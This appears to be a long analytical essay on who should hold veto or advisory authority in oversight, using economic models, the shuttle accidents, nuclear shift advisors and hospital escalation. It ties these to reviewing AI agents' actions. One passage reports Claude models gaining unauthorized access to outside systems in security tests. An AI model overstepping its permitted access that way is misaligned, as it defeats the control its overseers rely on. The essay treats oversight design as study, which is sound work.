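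|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.692 | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.728 | 0.70 | 0.740 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.63 | 0.781 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.908 | 0.55 | 0.845 |

A mediocre AI leaves the organization worse off than no AI, because the person's effort drops by more than the AI contributes. If the AI has the final say, E must reach 0.75 before the organization does as well as it would without the AI. The size of this effect depends on the cost function. With the one used here, a person working alone always learns the answer, so a weak AI has nothing to add. People who miss things even when they try hard would benefit more from its help.

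The paper also gives a shortcut for this cost function, under which the AI should always have authority. This contradicts the paper's payoffs, which favour giving the person authority when α = 0.8 and E = 0.6. When α is greater than E, those payoffs imply that the AI should decide if (1 − E)² is at least (1 − Eβ)(1 − E/α).

Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may sometimes want a less reliable AI than it could build, or one whose choices annoy its staff, so that people keep making an effort. This is poor advice for safety monitoring, because a deliberately weakened monitor would miss harm that nobody else may catch. Planted cases like those in the audit could give reviewers a reason to stay alert without making the AI worse.

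The model also assumes that an AI that knows the answer picks what the principal wants. Athey and colleagues relax this by letting the AI sometimes recommend a worse option, but they assume the error rate is known. When humans oversee an AI agent, they can't be certain of its aims or its error rate, so the model is a better guide to how people react to an AI helper than to how much authority an AI should have.

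### Advice or delegation when the reviewer already knows

Some reviewers see the answer almost at once, as the pharmacist would with the tenfold limit. Effort then matters little, and the main question is whether the reviewer will report honestly what she sees. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares asking an informed agent for advice with letting the agent decide. It finds that the principal should delegate unless the conflict between the two is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

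In the usual example, the decision is a number on a scale, such as how far to raise a dose limit. The best choice for the veto holder is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the reviewer knows θ, and she prefers a slightly higher number, θ plus a fixed bias. The veto holder's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and θ.

If he delegates, she chooses θ plus the bias every time, so his loss is the bias squared, or 0.010 when the bias is 0.1.

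If he asks for advice, she cannot credibly report an exact number. He would expect her to add 0.1 and would subtract it, so she would add more. Only a vague report is credible. At a bias of 0.1, she can say "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. He then picks the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to lie about whether θ is above or below 0.3. His expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, three times the loss from delegation.

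With a bias of 0.3, no report is credible, so he ignores her and chooses 0.5. His expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If he delegated, it would be 0.090, so he should keep the decision. Delegating is better only when the bias is below about 0.29.

Advice compares worst with delegation when the adviser and the decision-maker nearly agree. According to *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013), the loss from advice for a small bias is about a third of the bias, while the loss from delegation is the bias squared. At a bias of 0.01, that is 0.0033 against 0.0001. So a slight conflict of interest does surprisingly large damage to advice, at least when the decision can take any value on a scale.

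Kolotilin and colleagues also study a compromise in which the principal rules out some decisions in advance but keeps the final choice among the rest. Their example is tenure, where a university can only promote a candidate or let them go, even though it could imagine many arrangements in between. With fewer options, the principal has less room to adjust for the agent's bias, so the agent has less reason to exaggerate. For a small bias, the principal's loss is about four thirds of the bias squared, nearly as small as under delegation, and the compromise does better than full delegation once the bias exceeds about 0.197. The hospital could similarly allow only three or four standard limits for each drug and ask the pharmacist which one fits.

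### When keeping a veto helps

Dessein finds that a veto holder who lets the reviewer decide but keeps a right to refuse is typically worse off than under full delegation, unless the conflict of interest between them is extreme.

To see why on the same scale, suppose that the bias is again 0.1 and that a refusal leaves the old limit in place, at 0. When hardly any change is needed, the reviewer's extra 0.1 is worse for the veto holder than no change, so he distrusts small proposals. In one equilibrium, a pattern that neither of them gains by departing from, he refuses every proposal between 0 and 0.4. A reviewer who sees that θ is 0.15 would like 0.25, but he would refuse that, so she asks for 0.4, which is closer to what she wants than 0 is. He accepts because proposals of exactly 0.4 come from cases where θ is between 0.1 and 0.3, and over those cases 0.4 is on average no worse for him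 than 0. His expected loss is 0.016, compared with 0.010 if he had given up the veto. Other equilibria give different figures, but in this one the veto does harm even though he never uses it, because it leads her to exaggerate.

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the agent drop low-quality proposals that would otherwise go ahead, and if such proposals are common enough. The benefit comes from deterring bad proposals, so it would not appear in a log of refusals.

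Both papers concern proposals that can vary in size. Much of oversight is simpler because a change either goes ahead or does not. The closest model is in *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014). A project is good or bad, and the agent has imperfect evidence about which. Rejecting it gives both sides a payoff of zero, and a bad project harms both equally. A good project benefits both but benefits the agent more, so the agent recommends acceptance on weaker evidence than the principal would require.

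Suppose half of all proposed changes are harmful, and approving a harmless change is worth 1 to the veto holder while approving a harmful one is worth −2. With no advice, he would refuse everything. The evidence about each change is a score from 0 to 1, and high scores are more common for harmless changes (in the paper's linear version, the density is 2s for harmless changes and 2(1 − s) for harmful ones). He would want to approve changes that score above 0.67. A reviewer who shares his payoffs but gets an additional 1 from each harmless change recommends approving those above 0.5. Following her advice is worth an average of 0.125 per proposed change to him, which is less than the 0.167 he would get if he could see the scores himself but more than the 0 he would get by refusing everything. He therefore follows her recommendations, and the result is the same as if he had delegated the decision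 to her.

This holds until her additional benefit reaches 3. Beyond that, he does better to ignore her advice and refuse every change, while delegation would lose him money. Advice is then safer than delegation only because he ignores it.

When the choice is yes or no, the veto holder can only follow the reviewer's recommendation or reject it. He cannot adjust it slightly to correct for her bias, and a small bias does not justify a rejection. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) makes the same point about discrete choices in general. On a continuous scale, however, any disagreement gives the principal a reason to override the recommendation, so the adviser distorts it.

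Advice has a further advantage if the veto holder has some evidence of his own. Garfagnini and colleagues compare advice with letting the agent decide after the principal has looked at that evidence. The two do equally well if the agent can only say yes or no, but advice does better if the agent can say more. For example, a pharmacist who can mark a change as dangerous, doubtful or fine gives the manager more information to combine with his own knowledge of the software than one who can only approve or reject it.

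They also find that advice works better than requiring both people to approve, which gives each a veto. A reviewer who leans towards approval becomes less careful under this rule, because her approval takes effect only if the other person approves too. Two vetoes can therefore provide less protection than expected. However, the model covers only reviewers who lean towards approval, and a pharmacist may well lean towards refusal.

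| Model | What people decide | What the veto holder knows | Result for the veto holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Tirole | Which of several actions to take | Everything, some of the time | Delegate if extra effort outweighs lost control |
| Dessein | A point on a scale | Only how likely each case is | Delegate unless the conflict is large; a veto usually hurts |
| Marino | The size of a proposal, which the agent may also drop | Less than the agent | A veto helps if it deters enough bad proposals |
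| Garfagnini and colleagues | Yes or no | Nothing, or some evidence of his own | Advice equals delegation, or beats it |

The accept-or-reject model fits the hospital's dose limits best as long as the manager can only approve or refuse what the agent proposes. If the pharmacist may also rewrite the limits, the decision is a choice from a range of values, and Dessein's warning about vetoes applies to the manager's right to refuse the pharmacist's version.

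Advice has one practical weakness, even where it performs as well as delegation in the models. *Optimally Biased Expertise* points out that an adviser may not investigate because the decision-maker ignores her, while he ignores her because she doesn't investigate, and neither can change this alone. In the paper's model, this cannot happen under delegation, which has only one equilibrium. A hospital that leaves its pharmacist in an advisory role should check from time to time whether the manager's decisions still change when her advice does.

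People in experiments do not follow these models closely. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which managers chose between asking an informed worker for a message and letting the worker pick one of three projects. The managers could also remove projects from the worker's list. In three of four possible situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Managers' decisions to delegate showed no clear relation to how often interests conflicted, but those who delegated removed more projects when conflict was more likely, as theory predicts. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they did not. Their messages were more informative than the simplest equilibria predict. Advice may therefore work better in practice than Dessein's example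 suggests, although a laboratory game with three projects is very different from a hospital.

### How well the models fit oversight

In most of these models, the person who allocates authority also bears the loss, but oversight exists largely to protect other people. Jensen and Meckling exclude such cases from their praise of markets, because decision-makers who do not bear all the harm their actions cause, as with pollution, will use their rights badly. The congruence parameter α has the same problem, since it measures whether the reviewer wants what the veto holder wants, and the two may agree perfectly on a change that harms patients.

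Counting the patients' interests can reverse the answer. Suppose E is still 0.6 and the efforts are still 0.4 and 0.7, and patients get 0.6 when the manager's favourite action goes ahead and 0.9 when the pharmacist's does. Patients can then expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.50 if the manager keeps authority, and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.74 if the pharmacist has it. With α = 0.7, the manager still expects more for himself by keeping it. Whoever assigns the veto should therefore not leave this calculation to its current holder. Making the holder liable for harm would bring his interests closer to the patients'. Aghion and Tirole report that some legal specialists think liability should also depend on real authority, so that directors who supervise fewer activities, and can follow each more closely, bear more of it.

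Rare disasters are harder to account for because α is an average. Suppose the reviewer's favourite action is worth 0.85 to the veto holder in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −100 in the remaining one. Then α is about 0.75, which is below the break-even point of 0.78, so he should keep authority. Without the rare case, α would be 0.85 and he should delegate. A record of several hundred decisions could easily contain no such case, and if he relied on it he would delegate when he should keep authority.

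Keeping authority protects him only as far as he can recognise the disaster. In the main example, the reviewer's choice prevails in 70% of decisions if she has authority and in 16% if he keeps it. With E = 0.1, the figures are 95% and 81%. An IT change manager who understands few of the changes would let through most of the disasters that a mistaken or careless pharmacist would let through.

Large losses can also be an argument for delegation. Kolotilin and colleagues find that the faster the loss grows with the size of the error, the better full delegation does compared with a principal who keeps the final choice among a few options. A delegate with a small, known bias is always slightly wrong, whereas a principal who relies on a coarse report is sometimes badly wrong. If disasters happen because the decision-maker doesn't know enough, the informed reviewer should therefore decide. But someone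 else needs a way to stop her if the danger is that she might want something terrible in rare cases.

An organization can often avoid this dilemma by making the worst options unavailable to everyone. Jensen and Meckling consider blanket rules crude, since a rule written without local knowledge forbids good actions along with bad ones, but they accept such rules for conduct that is almost never right, such as theft. A hard ceiling on opioid limits in the pump software would be one example. Close supervision also works better for this kind of conduct. In Aghion and Tirole's model, it discourages effort because nobody knows the right action in advance, but they note that more checking improves behaviour when both sides already know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement.

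Nobody at the hospital could put a reliable number on the reviewer's bias either. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) addresses this problem by judging each way of delegating by its worst-case regret, the largest expected shortfall from the best decision. It finds that a rule designed for the agent's largest possible bias gives the same guarantee when the true bias may be smaller. A designer can therefore work with an upper limit on the bias, provided that limit is correct.

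The models also treat the reviewer as caring about the outcome but not about her reputation. Real reviewers care about being proved right, and Garfagnini and colleagues note that a separate line of research covers experts with such professional motives. Fama and Jensen think these motives can help. They argue that outside directors monitor companies carefully because a visible failure would damage their reputation as experts.

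Reputation works less well when people can see only one of the two errors. If the pharmacist approves a harmful change, the accident shows that she was wrong, but if she refuses a harmless one, nobody finds out, because the change never runs. Suppose a change has a 5% chance of being harmful, and the hospital would lose 10 if it is harmful and gain 1 if not. On average the change is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the hospital wants it approved. A reviewer who loses 10 in reputation from an accident and gains only 0.1 from a useful change expects 0.095 − 0.5, a loss of about 0.4, and refuses. If she had a veto, she would therefore block harmless changes, whereas if she only advised, the manager could still overrule her. The hospital could correct some of this by including harmless changes among its planted cases and telling her how many of them she refused.

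## When the people who can judge cannot block

The models of advice assume that a reviewer's warning reaches the person who decides, but in an organization with several layers it may not. The pharmacist may keep a concern to herself, the IT change manager may hear it only as a mild remark, or he may hear it in full and approve the change anyway. Investigators of two space shuttle accidents found all three failures and recorded who said what to whom. Their reports help show where warnings fail and whether giving the reviewer a veto would have prevented this.

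### Challenger: an objection withdrawn overnight

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas leaked through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the events of the evening before the launch.

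Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that afternoon that the launch site might cool to 18°F (−8°C). In a conference call, they told NASA that the boosters' rubber O-rings would seal more slowly in the cold. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had got past the seals on that flight than on any other. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C), and Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

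Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, disputed this. They noted that soot had also passed the seals on a launch at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, could not quantify the risk when they asked him to. George Hardy of Marshall said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's objection.

That remark gave Thiokol real authority over the launch, but the company gave it up within about half an hour. Thiokol left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept making their case with sketches and photographs until they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then said management had to decide, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Without polling the engineers, four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend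 launching. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Thiokol's managers overruled the warning, and the officials who made the launch decision never heard it. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, chose not to tell Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme, although Reinartz's deputy had suggested it. When Reinartz and the booster manager, Larry Mulloy, telephoned Aldrich late that night, they discussed the ships that would recover the boosters from rough seas. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered an issue resolved at his level. At five the next morning they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the two organizations had settled it.

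Giving the head of engineering a veto might not have stopped the launch. Lund, who held that post, agreed with his engineers at first but then reversed himself. He later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its motor was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues had slipped into trying to prove that it would fail, which they could not do. A veto for Boisjoly or Thompson probably would have stopped the launch, because both opposed it to the end. Boisjoly did not ask for one, and he told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing an engineer.

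A different burden of proof could have had the same effect as a veto. Thiokol's final position was that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. With inconclusive data, a launch waits if the people who want it must show that it is safe, and goes ahead if the people who object must show that it is unsafe.

Several officials testified that they would have acted on the warning if they had received it. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said he would not have launched, and Lucas said he would have objected. Such statements are hard to check, and they are easy to make once seven people have died. Hardy's remark is better evidence because he made it before the launch and two other participants also remembered it.

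### How a warning about ice grew milder

That morning, another contractor, Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice on the launch tower might break loose and damage the heat-resistant tiles. The Rogers Commission heard from everyone who passed this warning along, so we can trace how its wording changed.

Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division from California, told his managers at the launch site to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought launching was unsafe. One of them, Robert Glaysher, told the launch meeting that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered hearing that Rockwell would not give an unqualified go, because the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify. He also recalled that Glaysher did not ask him to stop the launch.

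The Commission agreed with Aldrich that it was hard to find a no-launch recommendation in what Rockwell had said. It also criticised NASA for making a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe. Unlike the Thiokol engineers, Rockwell was in the room, and Aldrich asked for its position. It could have said no then, or telephoned an objection at any time before launch. More formal authority would have done little for Rockwell, because it would not state a conclusion. Donald Kutyna, a general on the Commission, observed that people at a launch conference must say whether they are go or no-go, and that "maybe" isn't an answer. The hospital could apply this by ending the pharmacist's flag with a plain question about whether she wants the change stopped, and recording her yes or no in her own words.

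### Columbia: the pictures nobody took

Seventeen years later, a block of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing at about 500 miles an hour. The damage let hot gas into the wing when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. For most of the 16-day flight, engineers wanted pictures of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have supplied. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what happened to their requests.

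Analysts who studied the launch film suspected damage on the second day of the flight and set out to get images. By that afternoon, before anyone had begun an analysis, the shuttle's managers had officially concluded that the strike was no danger and that analysis could wait until after a holiday weekend. Engineers at Boeing worked through the weekend using Crater, a program that predicts how deep debris will cut into the tiles. Earlier tests had checked it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam measured about 1,200. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this, partly because the program had overestimated damage in the tests with small pieces. They also extrapolated from tests with ice and judged that the foam would not have pierced the panels on the wing's front edge, where the hole turned out to be.

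The judges in this case knew that their estimate was poor and that a picture would improve it, but they did not know that the shuttle was doomed. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat protection system, wrote to a manager on the fourth day to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no reply. On the seventh day another manager, Wayne Hale, approached the Defense Department about images. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had the request cancelled after consulting managers who knew of no formal requirement for it. She did not ask the engineers who were assessing the damage. Rocha then wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to colleagues but never sent it, and later explained that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

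Under NASA's procedures, the group of engineers, called the Debris Assessment Team, should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a place under the programme's managers. Nobody classified it that way, so it had little guidance beyond a deadline. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the most compelling reason for the poor communication was that the team had no connection to the mission's managers.

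These engineers needed the right to start something, namely to order pictures. A veto would not have met that need, because the shuttle was already in orbit and had to come down eventually. They would almost certainly have used the right to order pictures, since images were on the agenda for the team's first formal meeting. It is less clear whether the crew would have survived. A study for the Board found that NASA might have been able to send another shuttle to fetch them if it had discovered the damage early and the hurried preparations had gone well.

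The difference matters for AI oversight because a judge who is unsure will often hesitate to refuse. If the pharmacist can only approve or block a change, she is in a difficult position when she has doubts about it. If she can also hold the change for an hour and have someone run it on a spare pump, she can resolve her doubts with little trouble.

In briefings to the Board, NASA described a culture in which any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the Board found that this did not match reality. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office without giving it that authority, and much of the safety staff still depended on the programmes they checked for funding. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety function hold one of three "keys" to each launch. The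 Board thought this imperfect but agreed that such a function should be able to stop preparations or intervene during a flight. The next section, on escalation paths, covers NASA's eventual answer, a separate technical authority.

### Which losses a veto prevents

| Warning | What happened to it | What more authority for the judge would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers to their managers | Heard and overruled | Probably stopped the launch, if the two who held out had the veto |
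| Marshall's managers to Aldrich | Never sent | Made the message unnecessary, if the engineers could already refuse |
| Rockwell to NASA about ice | Softened as it was passed on | Perhaps nothing, since Rockwell did not use the chance it had |
| Hale's request for images | Cancelled | Produced pictures, if the engineers could order them |
| Rocha's email | Written but never sent | Uncertain, since he was unwilling to go over his managers' heads |

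Giving the judge a veto works best for warnings that someone heard and overruled, because the judge has already reached a conclusion and stated it, and lacks only the power to enforce it. In theory, a veto prevents every other kind of loss too, since the judge can act on a warning without passing it to anyone for approval. But a person who won't send an email over a superior's head may also be unwilling to block that superior's project, which is more confrontational. Lund's reversal also suggests this. An organization that gives its judges the veto should therefore use the refusal exercise described earlier to check whether they use it when someone senior objects.

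### The reactor engineer who could only advise

The nuclear industry used separated and joined arrangements at the same time for the same job. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required reactor operators to have a *shift technical advisor*, an engineer or scientist with special training in how the plant behaves during accidents. The advisor would assess anything abnormal and advise the shift supervisor, who still made the decisions. The NRC considered this the preferable way to provide such expertise in the short term.

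The advice soon proved easy to ignore. NRC's *The Role of Shift Technical Advisors and Importance of Reporting Operational Events* (1981) warned that plants did not routinely consult the advisors about possible safety problems, and that many had not clarified how advisors and supervisors should work together. The hospital pharmacist would have the same problem if she could only advise. She may be excellent at judging doses, but she would depend on the manager to think of calling her.

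One solution was to give the advisor's job to someone who already had authority in the control room, a licensed senior operator. The NRC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, supported letting plants do this, but three members added separate comments to *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984). David Ward wanted supervisors to have engineering degrees and thought that a separate engineer would be a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. Harold Lewis also preferred to merge the roles. Jesse Ebersole objected because he valued the view of a third party who was not running the plant. Someone busy handling an emergency has little opportunity to step back and ask whether the crew has misunderstood it.

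Ebersole's example was an Air Florida jet that had hit a bridge in Washington. He believed a third person in the cockpit with an independent view would have prevented the crash. In its reply, NRC (1984) reported that its staff had telephoned the investigator in charge, who said a third crew member would not have made the difference. This counts against his example more than his argument, because a third crew member with flying duties is not an independent observer. The staff conceded that a joined advisor would find it harder to keep a separate perspective, but thought two advantages made up for this. Such a person would combine engineering with experience of running the plant, and the crew would accept them more readily.

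In 1985 the NRC allowed both arrangements but preferred the combined one, ideally with the shift supervisor filling both roles. Most plants did not follow this preference. A 1991 survey enclosed with Partlow (1992), *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader*, found that only 32 reactor units relied entirely on advisors in the combined role, while 79 had separate advisors.

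The NRC staff's observations gave each side of the 1984 argument some support. At several plants with separate advisors, the crew seemed to have little confidence in them. At 20 of the 79 units the advisor was only on call, and some plants provided the advisor with a place to sleep. Many advisors trained apart from the crews they would have to persuade. The staff thought a separate reporting line could make an advisor more objective but could also make the crew less willing to listen.

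Joined advisors, however, were drawn into operating the plant, much as Ebersole's objection implied. When a senior operator switched to the advisor's role during an event, the crew could have too few people left to direct the response, read out procedures and work the controls. Some advisors also had to make the official notifications. It was hard for one person to both follow the emergency procedures as part of the chain of command and assess the whole situation independently.

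Extra duties could cause the same trouble even when the roles stayed separate. At the Vermont Yankee plant, the advisor was also assigned to lead the fire brigade. Partlow told the plant that this clashed with the advisor's main duty, because a fire might cause an accident that the advisor would need to assess. At Yankee Rowe in 1991, after lightning had knocked out the normal telephones, the supervisor sent the advisor to another part of the site to call the plant manager.

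The NRC's staff described how well each arrangement worked but did not compare the safety records of the two groups of plants, so the evidence does not show which arrangement prevents more accidents. It does show that merging the roles keeps the advisor from being ignored but creates a workload problem. If the hospital gives the pharmacist the veto, it should also decide who takes over her other work when forty changes arrive during a crisis on the wards. The NRC has become less specific about the post. For plants under a newer set of licensing rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires engineering expertise to be available to the shift in all conditions, but does not require a particular advisor to supply it.

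### Tumbler Ridge: a power to report

In the OpenAI case described at the start, nobody disputes that some of the employees who reviewed the account in June 2025 urged the company to tell the police, and that OpenAI banned the account but did not tell them. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge followed in February 2026.

Lawsuits over the shooting allege that OpenAI's leadership overruled employees who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the lawsuits are right, the company overruled a warning, as Thiokol did. If OpenAI is right, the reviewers disagreed among themselves and those who wanted a report lost, which is at most a failure of judgement. The outcome doesn't show which account is true, because the police weren't alerted in either.

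Giving the employees who wanted a report the authority to make one would have changed what OpenAI did. It is much less certain that a report would have prevented the shooting, because the police would have had to take it seriously, find grounds to act and keep the person from getting a weapon for the next eight months.

The case is an imperfect guide to vetoes on AI actions because it concerned the power to report a user, and a mistaken report is harder to undo than a mistaken refusal. A wrongly refused dose limit can be approved the next day, whereas a wrong report may bring armed police to the home of someone who was writing a crime story.

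The question of how many people should be able to act alone applies to vetoes as well as reports. Suppose twelve reviewers, about as many as discussed the account, each wrongly see danger in 2% of harmless cases, their mistakes are independent, and any one of them can send a report. They would report 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, of the harmless users they review. Under the same assumptions, twelve people who could each veto an AI agent's action would wrongly block the same share of harmless actions. Real reviewers talk to each other and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Still, when every judge can act alone, even a group of careful people can report or block too many harmless cases.

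### Warnings that proved wrong

All these cases have a selection problem. Investigators looked into Challenger, Columbia and Tumbler Ridge because people died, then searched the records for anyone who had foreseen the danger. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened, makes the warnings they found look clearer than they did at the time. No matching report covers the launches that engineers opposed but that went well, or the users whom reviewers wanted to report but who never hurt anyone.

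Suppose that 20 of 1,000 launches will end in disaster, engineers object to 16 of those 20, and managers overrule every objection. Suppose also that the engineers object to 20% of the safe launches in one version of this example and 2% in another.

| | False-alarm rate 20% | False-alarm rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters with an ignored warning | 16 | 16 |
| Safe launches with an ignored warning | 196 | About 20 |
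| Share of objections that were right | 8% | 44% |

The accident reports would be identical, because each version produces sixteen inquiries that find an engineer who was right and a manager who did not listen. A reader can roughly estimate the detection rate from such reports, but not the false-alarm rate. Even the detection estimate will probably be too high, because after a disaster a vague remark may count as a warning.

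Rockwell's warning about ice is the only one in the shuttle reports that could count as wrong, because the Rogers Commission determined that the ice did not cause the accident. But the Commission still thought the decision to launch with that much ice questionable, and a warning about a risk can be sensible even if the harm never happens. If Rockwell had firmly refused, NASA would have postponed the launch, quite possibly to a warmer day, and the crew might have lived. Neither warning would then have appeared in an accident report.

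Safe outcomes are also an unreliable guide because spare margin can keep a real fault from causing an accident. After a seal in a booster's nozzle failed in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. Someone who scored warnings by outcome would count every earlier flight as a false alarm about the seals. But the seals had been damaged on some of those flights, and the margin had been enough. Managers drew a similar lesson from foam that had hit earlier shuttles without destroying one. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that even on the day of the accident Boisjoly could not have proved that the seals would fail in the cold, because five of them held.

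How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. In the version with the higher false-alarm rate, giving the engineers a veto would cause about twelve needless delays for every crew it saved. Most people would accept that if a delay meant a day or two, but Mulloy argued that a minimum of 53°F might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. The ratio is worse for reports to the police, because attackers are much rarer. If one in 10,000 reviewed users would go on to attack someone, and reviewers flagged 80% of the attackers and 2% of everyone else, the police would receive about 250 reports for every real attacker reported.

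An organization can collect part of the missing evidence itself. It can log every flag when the judge raises it, record whether the judge would stop the action, and later check what happened each time the veto holder went ahead anyway. This covers only the overruled flags. A refused change never runs, so the hospital has to rely on planted cases to evaluate the flags that the manager heeds.

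## Building an escalation path to the veto holder

If the hospital leaves the veto with the IT change manager, the pharmacist can protect patients only if her warnings reach him and he acts on them. Some warnings won't reach him, and he won't act on some of those that do.

### The escalation chain

The pharmacist's detection rate s was 0.8 in the planted-case test, where she only had to mark a change as harmful. At work she also has to send a flag that arrives before the change goes live, which happens with probability q. The manager then acts on a true flag with probability a and on a false one with probability b. The hospital therefore stops a share s × q × a of the harmful changes and f × q × b of the harmless ones.

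With q = 0.9 and a = 0.7, the share of harmful changes stopped is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504, or about half, even though no single rate looks alarming. Of the 20 dangerous changes in a year, the pharmacist misses 4, one or two of her correct flags don't reach the manager in time, and he overrules about 4 of those that do. Of her 50 false alarms, 45 also reach him, and if b is 0.3, he blocks 13 or 14 of those harmless changes.

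The formula is exact if the hospital measures each rate on the cases that got past the previous step. If it measured the rate a only on flags about glaring errors, the result would be too high, because the manager is probably harder to convince about subtle errors.

Perfecting *a* would stop 4.3 more dangerous changes a year, compared with 2.5 for *s* and 1.1 for *q*. The best repair also depends on cost, so the table compares three repairs using invented prices.

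| Repair | Cost a year | Effect | Extra dangerous changes stopped a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An on-call phone for flags | $5,000 | q rises from 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.9 | $5,600 |
| Flags that show the usual dose and the likely harm | $10,000 | a rises from 0.70 to 0.85 | 2.2 | $4,600 |
| A second pharmacist who reviews every change | $60,000 | s rises from 0.80 to 0.92 | 1.5 | $39,700 |

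Improving the flags is the cheapest fix here, and it makes the other fixes more worthwhile because fewer of the extra flags they produce are wasted. Once a is 0.85, the second pharmacist would stop 1.8 more dangerous changes a year instead of 1.5.

The hospital should also watch b. The manager could raise a to 1 by refusing everything the pharmacist flags, but that would also raise b to 1, and he would block 45 harmless changes a year. Giving him information he can check himself is better, because it helps him tell her true flags from her false ones.

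### Measuring each link

Drills can measure all of these rates. The hospital plants dangerous changes in the manager's real queue, with the technical lock described earlier, and records when the pharmacist opened each one, when she sent a flag, when the manager read it and when the change would have gone live. Afterwards it asks her whether she noticed the dangers she did not flag, because overlooking a danger lowers s, while noticing it and keeping quiet lowers q. To measure b, the pharmacist flags some harmless changes without telling the manager they are harmless.

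As in the planted-case test, a small sample gives a rough estimate. If the manager acts on 20 of 29 true flags, the 95% interval for *a* runs from 0.51 to 0.83.

Logs of real flags take less work to collect and record delays well, but they can't include flags that nobody sent. To find those, someone has to review the underlying actions. Anthropic did this after its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which was in an omitted set of transcripts where the model also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A search limited to places where people expect trouble will overestimate the detection rate.

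### Fixed triggers or discretion

Hospitals have been building escalation paths for decades. Traditionally, a nurse who saw a patient getting worse told a junior doctor, who passed the problem up through levels of seniority. *Rapid response systems* notes that this often took hours or days. In 1989 Liverpool Hospital in Sydney introduced a medical emergency team that ward staff could call directly when a patient met set criteria, such as very low blood pressure.

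The MERIT trial tested medical emergency teams in 23 Australian hospitals, of which 12 introduced a team and 11 carried on as before. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes two months of data collection, four months in which the hospitals with a new team educated staff, and then six months in which the teams operated. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths. Hillman and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2005 that hospitals with a team had 5.3 of these events per 1,000 admissions and the others had 5.9, a difference that chance could easily explain.

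The trial's results reflect how often staff called the teams more than how well the teams worked. Hillman and colleagues found that staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The criteria also missed many patients. According to *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, fewer than half of those with an urgent admission to intensive care had met them. Together, these figures suggest that the team was called for fewer than 15% of such patients. Even an excellent team could have done little for the rest. The old route may also have worked better than expected, since staff in both groups of hospitals referred about 90% of the patients who met the criteria to intensive care doctors.

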